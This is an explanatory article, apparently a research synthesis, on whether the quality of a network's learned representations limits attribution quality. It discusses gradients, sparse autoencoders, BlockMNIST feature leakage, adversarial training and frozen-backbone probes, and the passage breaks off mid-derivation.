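# Does the quality of a model's learned representations limit the quality of attributions?

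## What attributions measure and how they depend on representations

Attribution methods divide the credit for a neural network's output among the things that may have produced it. For a network that classifies medical scans, a method can score each pixel by how much it contributed to the diagnosis. Other methods score units inside the network or the examples it was trained on. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes three research communities that developed these methods largely separately, although their techniques overlap. Most of the techniques perturb something and measure the change in the output, take a gradient, or fit a linear approximation.

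A network processes its input in layers, and each layer turns one vector of numbers into another. The vector at a given layer is the network's representation of the input. If that vector summarizes the input badly, attributions that assign credit through it may also be bad. This depends on the kind of attribution and on what "bad" means for the representation and for the attribution.

### Representations and features

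*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2022) defines a representation of an $m$-dimensional data point as a list of $d$ numbers, each a fixed function of the data point, with $d$ much smaller than $m$. A common way to obtain one is to train a network to predict labels and then keep the output of its top layer. The part of the network that produces the representation is called the backbone, and the small classifier on top of it is called the head. To find out what a representation contains, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as a word's part of speech, from frozen activations. A successful probe shows that the property can be decoded from the layer, but not that the rest of the network uses it.

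Here, a feature is a property of the input that the model encodes. Much of the literature on saliency maps uses the word for pixels and words, which are called "input parts" here. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, is stricter and counts a structure in activation space as a feature only if it predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour related to that concept. Most methods assume that the structure is a direction, so that projecting the activation vector onto it gives the feature's strength. The survey treats this assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

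Entanglement and superposition are different ways for features to share space. In entanglement, one unit or direction carries several properties. Wang and Jordan give the example of a single dimension that encodes both an animal's fur and the background lighting. In superposition, a model encodes more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles, so a measurement along one picks up a little of the others. Superposition produces units that respond to unrelated concepts, but such units can also arise without it. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which they arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature.

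A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling mixed activations apart. It is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$h = \sum_j f_j v_j + b + \epsilon$$

Here $v_j$ is a dictionary direction, $f_j$ is how strongly it is active on this input, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon$ is the part the sum fails to reconstruct. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the $f_j$, and the second penalty pushes most of the $f_j$ to zero. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 64 times as many dictionary directions as activation dimensions. The error term still accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but reproduces a layer's output from that layer's input, so its features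 can replace the layer in an analysis. Researchers use both tools to draw attribution graphs, whose nodes are learned features and whose edges estimate the effect of one feature on another or on the output.

### Three kinds of credit

For input parts, the simplest score is gradient times input. Let $F$ be the function from the input $x$ to one output number, such as the probability of a class. The score for input part $i$ is

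$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, the gradient times the input is the coefficient times the value, which practitioners already inspect. In a deep network, this method can fail badly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable function, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although raising it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

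Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ (a black image, for instance) to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1, which equals the whole change in the output. In general, the scores over all input parts add up to the change in the output, $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

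The same calculation works inside the network. If $y$ is an output score and $f_j$ is the activation of a feature, the credit for the feature is

$$c_j = f_j \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial f_j} = f_j \,(v_j \cdot \nabla_h y)$$

The expression on the right follows from the chain rule, because $h$ is a linear sum of the features. It depends on how active the feature is, which direction the dictionary assigns to it, and how the rest of the network responds to movement in that direction. An error in any of these directly affects the score.

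Marks and colleagues use this quantity to estimate how much the model's output would change if the feature were set to zero or to the value it takes on a contrasting input. For a sentence that begins "The teacher", one might insert the activation from "The teachers" and measure how far the output shifts from "is" to "are". Measuring the change directly takes a separate run for each feature, whereas the gradient gives all the estimates from two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate was accurate for most SAE features but too low in the earliest layers, so they averaged gradients over ten points between the two activation values. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies the same averaging to larger components, such as attention heads.

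Even with averaging, these scores are approximations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating features with large scores as candidates and checking them by removing or replacing them. A score can also be correct without showing what a unit does. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) constructs a network that adds the four numbers 3, 4, 5 and 2. One internal unit holds 3 + 4 and another holds 5 + 2. Both sums equal 7, and both units receive the same integrated gradient, although they have different roles. A single number per unit cannot show this difference, though Geiger and colleagues do not call that a flaw in the method.

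For training examples, the form that depends most directly on representations is an inner product. Let $r(x)$ be the embedding of an input, often the activation vector of the penultimate layer. The credit that a training example $z$ receives for the model's output on $x$ is

$$s(x, z) = r(x)^\top r(z)$$

*An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021) includes two variants of similarity-based attribution, cosine similarity and negative squared distance. Taken literally, though, training data attribution measures a counterfactual effect, which is how the prediction would change if an example were removed and the model retrained. Using similarity to estimate that effect requires an assumption, which *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) states openly, that training on similar examples is more likely to reduce the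 loss than training on unrelated ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does not make this assumption and offers retrieval by similarity only as evidence of what the model represents alike.

*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh et al., 2018) showed that if a classifier's last layer is linear and regularised, its score for a class before the final activation function can be written as a weighted sum of similarities between the test input and the training examples, where similarity is the inner product of their features. The similarities are therefore part of the calculation that produces the prediction. The weights matter as much as the similarities, though, so a training example close to the test input can lower the score if its weight is negative.

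### Dependence on the function and dependence on internals

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed that attribution methods should satisfy implementation invariance, which means giving the same scores for any two functionally equivalent networks. Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give equal outputs for all inputs, even if they compute them differently. Plain gradients and integrated gradients meet this requirement because they depend only on the function $F$. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation do not. They pass credit backwards through the layers using finite differences instead of derivatives, and the chain rule does not hold for finite differences, so the scores depend on the network's intermediate layers.

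A bad representation can affect an integrated-gradients map only by changing the function the network computes. If someone scrambled a layer and adjusted the next one to compensate exactly, the map would not change.

However, computing the same function is a much stronger condition than giving the same answers on the test set. In the blog post *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, surajsrinivas points out that two models can agree on infinitely many inputs and still have very different gradients. Training constrains the outputs at the data points but does little to constrain the slopes between them. Integrated gradients also uses the slopes along a path of dimmed images, few of which resemble anything in the training set. So two backbones with equal accuracy may well yield different maps, and both maps may correctly describe their own models.

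Unlike pixel gradients, credit to internal units depends on how a layer represents information, as an invented example shows. Suppose a layer has two units, one holding the amount of fur in an image (say 4) and the other the brightness of the lighting (say 2), and the output is the fur value. Activation times gradient gives the units 4 and 0. If the units instead hold the sum and difference of those values, 6 and 2, and the next layer averages them, the output still equals the fur value for every image, so no pixel's gradient changes. But the units now get credits of 3 and 1. If the lighting drops to 0, the credits become 2 and 2, although the output is still 4.

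The second layer keeps all the information, and a linear probe would recover the fur value from either version. Someone who knew the right directions could also correct the credit, which is again 4 for fur when measured along (1, 1) and 0 for lighting when measured along (1, −1). This kind of entanglement misleads a reader who looks at single units, but a good dictionary removes the problem.

Whether a real network's units can be mixed without changing its computation depends on the layer. Barez and colleagues note that an activation function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately and so makes the individual axes meaningful in the layers where it applies. In a transformer's residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, nothing singles out the axes, and a rotation preserves the computation. More broadly, surajsrinivas argues that internal features are arbitrary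 in general, since an invertible transformation can make them unintelligible without changing what the model does, and that training has to impose structure if anyone is to rely on it. That seems right about what is possible, but how arbitrary the features of ordinarily trained networks are has to be measured.

### What counts as quality

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution matches what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces people. A text generator trained on human-written explanations can produce plausible explanations with no guarantee that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst of all when an explanation has legal consequences. Under Camburu's definition, reproduced in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*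 (2023), a faithful explanation need not contain the right argument for solving the task.

Testing faithfulness takes an intervention. Marks and colleagues, for example, keep a chosen set of features $C$ running, set everything else to its average value, and compute

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the performance measure, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything set to its average. A value of 1 means that the chosen set accounts for all of the performance above that floor. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes (SAE features and error terms) explained most of it, while about 1,500 neurons explained half. The comparison flatters the features somewhat, since an error term is a whole vector and a neuron is one number. Interventions on pixels have a difficulty of their own: an image with altered pixels may look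 like nothing in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone.

Localization is the share of attribution that falls on the object a human would point to, usually marked by a hand-drawn box. It is easy to compute, but it is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients also highlight the leaf. If the network uses the leaf, a map confined to the butterfly would score higher on localization but be less faithful to the network.

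An attribution's usefulness is measured on a stated task, such as finding mislabelled training data or repairing a classifier, by whether the task goes better with the attribution than without it. An attribution can be faithful but useless, as with the two units that both hold 7.

Representation quality also has more than one part. Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022), in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, observe that in practice people judge a representation by its performance on a downstream task. Such a test shows whether the representation contains task information, but its reliability depends on the test data. Wang and Jordan describe a network that learns to treat grass as a sign of dogs, which will perform well until it is tested on images of dogs indoors.

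A representation can hold all the task information and still fail in other ways. It may not separate properties such as fur and lighting. It may not preserve spatial content. Many methods compute a coarse map from a deep layer and enlarge it to the size of the image, which assumes that the activation at each position still describes the image patch at that position. Its directions may also not be reproducible across training runs, though the evidence for this mostly concerns SAEs. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of an SAE's dictionary features stay the same when only the random seed changes, though broad clusters of meaning are more stable. The backbone is fixed in this case, so the instability comes from the SAE.

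Bertolini and colleagues proposed using attributions to score representations. Their measure of informativeness compares the attribution map for a real image with the map for random noise, and their measure of disentanglement is the variance among the maps for different dimensions. Both scores tracked the intended properties in their experiments. However, they are a poor choice for testing whether good representations lead to good attributions, because the scores are themselves computed from attributions.

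### The argument and its equivocation

The argument that representation quality limits attribution quality is that attributions are computed from representations, so when poor representations lose or mix information about the input, the attributions inherit the defect.

The opening premise is literally true of credit to internal features and of inner products between embeddings. For input gradients it is true in a weaker sense. Write the network as a backbone $h$ followed by a head $g$, so that $F(x) = g(h(x))$. The chain rule gives

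$$\nabla_x F = J_h(x)^\top \, \nabla_h g$$

where the matrix $J_h$ records how each part of the representation responds to each input part. The gradient does pass through the representation. But suppose that the backbone has lost all information about some region of the image, so that changes there never alter $h$. The corresponding entries of $J_h$ are zero and the region receives no credit. That is the correct result, since the output cannot depend on the region either. Sundararajan and colleagues even list it among their axioms: an input on which the function does not depend must get an attribution of zero.

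In the premise, "defect" means that the representation lacks something the task requires, but in the conclusion a reader takes it to mean that the attribution is wrong about the model. If a network classifies a picture of a dog by the grass, a heat map that highlights the grass is accurate and reveals something very useful about the network, even though it localizes the dog poorly and looks like a failure of the method.

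Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on short biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the label perfectly. On a balanced set that included female professors and male nurses, the classifier got the profession right 61.9 percent of the time, and its outputs matched gender 87.4 percent of the time. The attribution analysis returned 67 features. The researchers inspected them and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including features that promote female-associated words. This is a poor explanation if attributions are supposed to point to the right evidence for the profession. But when the researchers switched off those 55 features, accuracy on the profession rose to 88.5 percent and agreement with gender fell to 54.0 percent, near chance. The method had used no labels that separated profession from gender. An analysis that listed only profession words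 would not have helped them make this correction.

The argument still holds in a narrower form, since a poor representation can produce an unfaithful attribution, though how often it does is an empirical question. Mixing, unlike loss, can make the credit assigned to single units misleading even when the model computes sensible things, as in the fur and lighting example. For attribution to training examples, the embedding may group inputs by something other than what drove the prediction, in which case similarity is no longer a guide to influence. Representations can also affect attributions indirectly, through the shape of the function, because estimates from a local slope are less reliable when the network's output bends sharply between nearby inputs.

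### Where a fault can lie

An attribution map that misses the object has at least four possible explanations. The backbone may have discarded the relevant information or never learned it. The head may rely on the wrong part of a representation that contains everything needed. The attribution method may misrepresent a model that is working well, as gradient times input does where the model's function is flat. If the analysis uses an SAE or a transcoder, the dictionary may leave part of the activation in the error term or divide the activation space into features that another training run would not reproduce.

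These faults are hard to tell apart. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish errors in the model from errors in the attribution method, or either from artefacts of perturbing the data. Changing one component while holding the rest fixed can separate them. In the biographies experiment, removing features without further training was enough to produce a good classifier of professions, so the backbone already carried the information and the fault lay in what the head had learned to use. The choice of units also mattered. On the same backbone, Marks and colleagues tried neurons in place of SAE features and found almost none that they could interpret. Even when they used the balanced labels to pick the 55 neurons to remove, accuracy on the profession reached only 75.5 percent.

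## Standard and adversarially trained networks on the BlockMNIST images

Adversarial training changes what a network learns without changing its architecture, so it offers one way to see whether attributions change along with the learned representation. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compared the input gradients of ordinary networks with those of adversarially trained ones, and several later papers build on their experiments. Ordinary ("standard") training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss $L$ on each image $x$ with label $y$. Adversarial training first searches for the small change $\delta$ to the image that raises the loss most, within a size limit $\epsilon$, and then adjusts the weights on the changed image:

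$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y; \theta) \Big]$$

Researchers call the resulting network robust, because small changes to an image are less likely to alter its prediction.

### The digit block and the null block

Each BlockMNIST image consists of two squares of 28 by 28 pixels, placed one above the other in random order. One contains a 0 or 1 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and this digit determines the label. The other, the null block, contains the same pattern of lines in every image, so it carries no information about the label.

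Shah and colleagues trained two architectures on these images, an 18-layer convolutional network (ResNet18) and a fully connected network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP). Standard and robust versions both reached 99.99 percent test accuracy. For each image, they took the gradient of the winning class's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, and ranked the pixels by the size of their gradients. Large gradients appeared on both the digit and the null block in the standard networks, but only on the digit in the robust networks. The result was the same whether the networks classified 2 against 4, 3 against 7 or all ten digits.

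The researchers ruled out the random initial weights as the source of the stray gradients. On four ordinary image datasets, gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them.

They also set every pixel of the null block to zero, and the predictions stayed the same on almost every image. They concluded from this and the accuracy that the networks base their predictions solely on the digit. The test does not quite show this, because a predicted class can stay the same while its score changes. Occlusion, a method that covers a patch of the image and measures the change in the output, also highlighted the null block in the standard networks, which suggests that the score depends somewhat on that block.

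### Feature leakage

Shah and colleagues explain the stray gradients as "feature leakage", in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where the informative pattern appears in other images. If the digit is at the bottom of an image, the top still gets a large gradient because the digit is at the top in half of the training images.

BlockMNIST-Top, a second dataset used to test this, always has the digit on top. The gradients of standard networks trained on these images highlighted the digit and suppressed the null block. The leakage disappeared without adversarial training, although the digits and the line pattern were the same as before.

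The accuracy of the networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top also fell from 100 percent to about 55 percent when the digit moved to the bottom, so even the convolutional network had learned to detect digits at a particular position. A network trained on the original BlockMNIST has to detect digits in both positions, and it presumably remains sensitive to digit-like strokes in both, whichever one holds the digit.

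Leakage also occurs with attribution methods other than plain gradients. Besides occlusion, the researchers tried integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation (which discards negative values on the backward pass) and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image). All of them highlighted the null block in standard networks. The leakage disappeared in robust networks, except with layer-wise relevance propagation on the ResNet.

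### The same effect with ten numbers

The theorem in the paper concerns a simpler dataset, and its smallest version can be worked by hand. Each input is a list of ten numbers, of which nine are zero. One of the first five is +1 or −1, and that value is the label. The last five never carry information. An example with the label +1 is

$$x = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$$

The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width. If training such a network converges, it converges to a solution with the largest possible margin, meaning that the least confident correct score is as high as it can be. Shah and colleagues prove that there is a solution of this kind whose gradient is equally large on all five relevant coordinates and zero on the other five. For this dataset, the solution in their proof reduces to

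$$f(x) = c\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5)$$

as long as the sum lies between −1 and 1. The gradient is $c$ on each of the first five coordinates, whichever of them holds the signal. When the researchers trained real networks with 10,000 hidden units on these data, the networks classified every test example correctly and gave the five coordinates equal weight.

This gradient correctly measures local sensitivity, because raising $x_1$ by a small amount changes the sum exactly as much as raising $x_3$ does. But it is misleading as a measure of relevance. Setting $x_3$ to zero removes the whole score, while setting $x_1$ to zero changes nothing because it is already zero. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros would both attribute the whole score to $x_3$.

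In their appendix, Shah and colleagues accept much of this. They describe the gradient in the null block as reflecting counterfactual changes, which seems natural in hindsight, but point out that a user who wants to know which part of this image mattered will misread the gradient. Integrated gradients solves the problem with the ten numbers but not on BlockMNIST, probably because the null block is not blank. Its lines differ from the baseline, so the method assigns them attribution if the score depends on them.

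Adversarial training seems to produce a different function. Suppose an attacker may shift every number by up to 0.35. Lowering all five relevant numbers by that amount takes their sum in the example from 1 to −0.75, which flips the prediction. Shah and colleagues conjecture that a robust network instead gives each coordinate its own hidden units, with a threshold. Up to a constant, the function is

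$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_i - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_i - 1)\big]$$

A coordinate now contributes only if its size exceeds one third. After the same attack, $x_3$ is 0.65 and contributes 0.95, while the other four coordinates contribute −0.05 each. The total is 0.75, so the prediction does not change. On the original example, the units for the other coordinates are inactive, so only $x_3$ has a nonzero gradient.

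The researchers conjecture, but could not prove, that adversarial training leads to this function. They state the conjecture for limits close to 0.5, where these exact coefficients would fail the same attack, so at best the general form is right. Their trained networks resemble the function. With a limit of 0.35, the gradients highlighted the signal coordinate. In a wider network, the most influential hidden units each aligned with one coordinate, and most had negative biases, which act as thresholds.

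### Whether the representation is responsible

In the ten-number example, the robust network has both a cleaner gradient and a less entangled representation. Hidden units in the standard solution respond to the sum of five coordinates, while each unit in the conjectured robust solution responds to only one. This difference in representation might explain the cleaner gradient.

Giving each coordinate separate units is not enough to remove the leakage. Suppose a third network has a pair of units for each relevant coordinate, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2 + x_i)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2 - x_i)$. Half the difference between them is $x_i$ for any value between −2 and 2. No unit mixes coordinates, but if the head adds up these halved differences, the output is still $x_1 + \dots + x_5$ and the gradient is still equal on all five. The threshold in the robust network removes the leakage, and it also changes the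 function.

The representation does set a limit in the other direction. If the hidden layer holds only the sum $s = x_1 + \dots + x_5$, then for any head $g$ the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\, g(s)}{\partial x_i} = g'(s) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 5$$

No head can produce a gradient that singles out $x_3$, because the sum does not preserve which coordinate carried the signal. In this example, separate units are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a gradient that points to the signal. A gradient that is equal across the coordinates is still the true gradient of its network, so the poor representation limits localization but not the gradient's faithfulness.

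The image experiments cannot separate the effect of the representation from the effect of the function the network computes, because adversarial training changes both. This is true even when accuracy stays the same, as it does on BlockMNIST.

According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that one can arbitrarily alter a standard classifier's gradients without affecting its loss or accuracy. One way is to add the same function of the image to every class's logit. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so they stay the same while each logit's gradient changes. Adding this function cannot explain the results of Shah and colleagues on photographs. They repeated those tests with gradients of the loss, which the added function does not change, and standard networks still did badly.

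### DiffROAR on photographs

In photographs, nobody knows in advance which pixels carry the label, so Shah and colleagues devised a measure called DiffROAR. It extends remove-and-retrain (ROAR), a method by Hooker and colleagues. The researchers rank the pixels of every image by gradient size and make two versions of the dataset. One keeps only the top $k$ percent of pixels in each image and sets the rest to zero, and the other does the same with the bottom $k$ percent. They then train a new network of the same architecture on each version and subtract the test accuracies:

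$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k)$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for learning the task than those with the largest.

Standard ResNets had negative scores when $k$ was below about 40 percent. This held for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and for ResNet18 on ImageNet-10, which has 80,000 photographs in ten broader groups. The scores were not far below zero. In the plots by Shah and colleagues, the lowest marks on the vertical axes are −0.05 for CIFAR-10 and −0.10 for ImageNet-10. Robust networks scored above zero at every $k$ below 100 percent, and their scores rose with the size limit $\epsilon$ used in training.

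Whether a standard network scores below zero depends on the network and the data. A standard MLP scored above zero on photographs of house numbers and about as well as a random ranking on pictures of clothing. With $k$ at 20 percent, three other convolutional architectures scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after standard training and about 15 after adversarial training. The evidence is therefore stronger for the gap between standard and robust networks than for the claim that standard gradients point away from the useful pixels.

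DiffROAR also differs from faithfulness as defined earlier, because it measures only what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels and never runs the original network on the masked images. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the new network learns the same features as the original. When they skipped the retraining, the contrast between standard and robust MLPs disappeared, and both scored above zero.

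Other measures have problems too. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) found that ROAR and three rival tests often rank attribution methods differently. It also cites work by Poppi and colleagues in which Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong method, beat the best real methods on existing measures.

### Off-manifold robustness

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives the most developed explanation for the cleaner gradients of robust networks. It starts from the idea that natural images fill only a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. At any image, the gradient has one part along this surface and one perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface turns the image into another plausible image, while moving off it adds what looks like noise.

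Their first theorem connects the direction of the gradient with the network's response to noise. For a small random change $u$, the output changes by about $\nabla f(x) \cdot u$. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the average squared change is $\sigma^2 \|\nabla f\|^2$. If only the perpendicular part of the noise, $u_{\text{off}}$, is added, it is $\sigma^2 \|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2$. As the noise shrinks to zero,

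$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)]^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u)-f(x)]^2} = \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

A network that barely responds to off-manifold noise therefore has a gradient that lies almost entirely along the manifold, and vice versa.

Robust training usually penalises sensitivity in all directions alike, but it should flatten the function in the off-manifold directions in particular because, as Srinivas and colleagues point out, the training images all lie on the manifold. The network needs some slope along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so reducing it there raises the training loss. The penalty can remove slope in the perpendicular directions without raising the training loss.

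They also divide an image into the signal, which carries information about the label, and the distractor, which is the rest. They prove that the best possible classifier for a task has zero gradient on the distractor. No BlockMNIST image has a second digit in place of the null block, so the training data do not constrain how the score changes as such a digit begins to appear. A standard network's score can therefore change steeply in that direction, which is the kind of freedom surajsrinivas describes, but adversarial training penalises this steepness.

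On CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues estimated the manifold with an autoencoder and trained ResNet18 networks with increasing robustness. Networks with little or no robustness were more sensitive to noise off the manifold than on it. As robustness increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant, and the gradients became more like those of a generative image model, which served as a stand-in for the best possible classifier. With still more robustness, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients became less like the generative model's.

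More robustness is therefore not always better. Shah and colleagues found that DiffROAR rose with every increase in $\epsilon$ they tried, so either they did not reach the point where more robustness stops helping, or the two measures give different results.

A test closer to BlockMNIST used MNIST digits with an added letter "A" as a distractor. The standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter. On this dataset, at least, the two networks differed only in degree. Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces off-manifold robustness. Their account refers only to the network's function and its slopes, so it does not require the robust network to have a better hidden representation.

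*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that reconstruct private training images from a classifier. Robust classifiers leak more, and the alignment of their gradients with the signal manifold is one possible reason. Alignment was associated with leakage but predicted it far less well than robustness did. The share of variation that alignment accounted for (a pseudo-$R^2$) was 0.244 on the data used for fitting and 0.085 on test data. This indirectly suggests that the direction of the gradient captures only part of what robust training changes in a network.

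### Tests of faithfulness since 2025

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared standard and adversarially trained networks on three image datasets. They measured faithfulness with ROAD, which removes the highest-ranked pixels and records how quickly the same network's accuracy falls. A higher score means a more faithful map. They also measured sparsity, or how much a map concentrates credit on a few pixels. The table lists the standard network's value first, then the adversarially trained network's.

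| Dataset | Test accuracy (%) | Sparsity, plain gradient | ROAD, plain gradient | ROAD, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 → 79.9 | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 → 80.5 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 0.42 → 0.49 |
| ImageNette | 96.3 → 70.8 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.33 → 0.40 |

Adversarial training made the plain gradient maps sparser but barely changed their faithfulness. Integrated gradients improved on two of the three datasets. These effects are much weaker than the contrast DiffROAR shows. However, ROAD scores are hard to compare between networks because a robust network may lose accuracy at a different rate when pixels are removed. The robust networks were also considerably less accurate on unaltered images, unlike those on BlockMNIST.

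People nevertheless preferred the maps from adversarially trained networks. Bhusal and colleagues showed plain gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students, who rated on a five-point scale how much each map made them trust the classification. The average rating was 2.02 for standard networks and 3.08 for adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training had changed the ROAD score on the same two datasets by −0.01 and 0.03, so the gain was mostly in plausibility.

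The maps of robust networks changed less when the researchers added noise to the image, but they changed more relative to the change in the network's output. Stability alone doesn't make a map a good explanation, since a map that is the same for every image is perfectly stable and explains nothing. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) similarly notes that training methods that stabilise attribution maps do not guarantee that the network uses the right features. Outside images, adversarial training may not improve explanations at all. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that in other kinds of data, robust features need not match patterns that people can recognise, and that adversarial training can make explanations less faithful.

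Two recent methods produce cleaner maps without adversarial training. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) presents one of them, tested on a standard BlockMNIST network that was 99.17 percent accurate but whose integrated gradients attributions leaked. Editing the network's weights with a single cleaned example markedly reduced the leakage, with comparable or higher accuracy. This fits the account in terms of slopes, since the edit changes the function, but it also shows that leakage can be reduced without fully retraining the network.

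Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, changed the attribution method but not the network. In an ordinary gradient calculation, a ReLU unit with a negative input passes nothing back, so a slight change to the image can remove part of the map. Their method replaces this hard switch with a gradual one on the backward pass. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three standard pretrained networks, and it improved results in 46 of 60 comparisons on measures of faithfulness, stability and localization. Some of the maps show recognisable parts of the target class. Since the representation and the function were unchanged, a noisy gradient map is weak evidence that a network has learned a poor representation. However, the new maps are no longer gradients of the function, and Shah and colleagues note that several earlier methods with altered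 backward passes failed basic checks of whether their maps depend on the model.

### Robust training and superposition

Some researchers have looked for the effect of robust training directly in the representation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that attacks exploit superposition by adding up many small overlaps between feature directions to produce a feature that is not in the image. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training discards features that attackers can easily manipulate, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space. The discarded features overlapped with others more than the retained ones did.

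If this held generally, robust networks would have cleaner representations as well as cleaner gradients, and the first might explain the second. However, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They trained an SAE on a layer's activations and computed each dictionary feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation. From these shares they estimated how many features the layer effectively encodes per neuron:

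$$\psi = \frac{e^{H(p)}}{N}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of neurons, and a value of $\psi$ above 1 indicates superposition. Adversarial training reduced the number of effective features on complex tasks or in small networks. It increased the number on simple tasks with spare capacity, even though the networks also became more robust. BlockMNIST looks more like a simple task with spare capacity, since it has only two digits and the networks classify it almost perfectly. If so, adversarial training on BlockMNIST made the gradients cleaner while the network represented more features in each layer.

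## The same frozen backbone with different classifier heads

Freezing the backbone gives a cleaner test than adversarial training, which changes the representation and the function together. If two heads receive identical activations but their attribution maps differ, the representation cannot have caused the difference. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle et al., 2025) ran this test on backbones pretrained in five ways and found large differences between the maps. This is the strongest evidence against the view that representation quality alone limits attribution quality.

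### Two training losses for a linear head

In their main comparison, Gairola and colleagues froze several ResNet-50 backbones and trained a linear head on each to classify ImageNet photographs, once with cross-entropy loss and once with binary cross-entropy. One backbone had learned from labelled images, and CLIP had learned to match images with captions. MoCov2, BYOL and DINO had learned without labels, by giving similar representations to altered copies of the same image.

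If $h$ is the representation of an image, a linear head gives class $k$ the logit $z_k = w_k \cdot h$. For an image whose correct class is $y$, the two losses are

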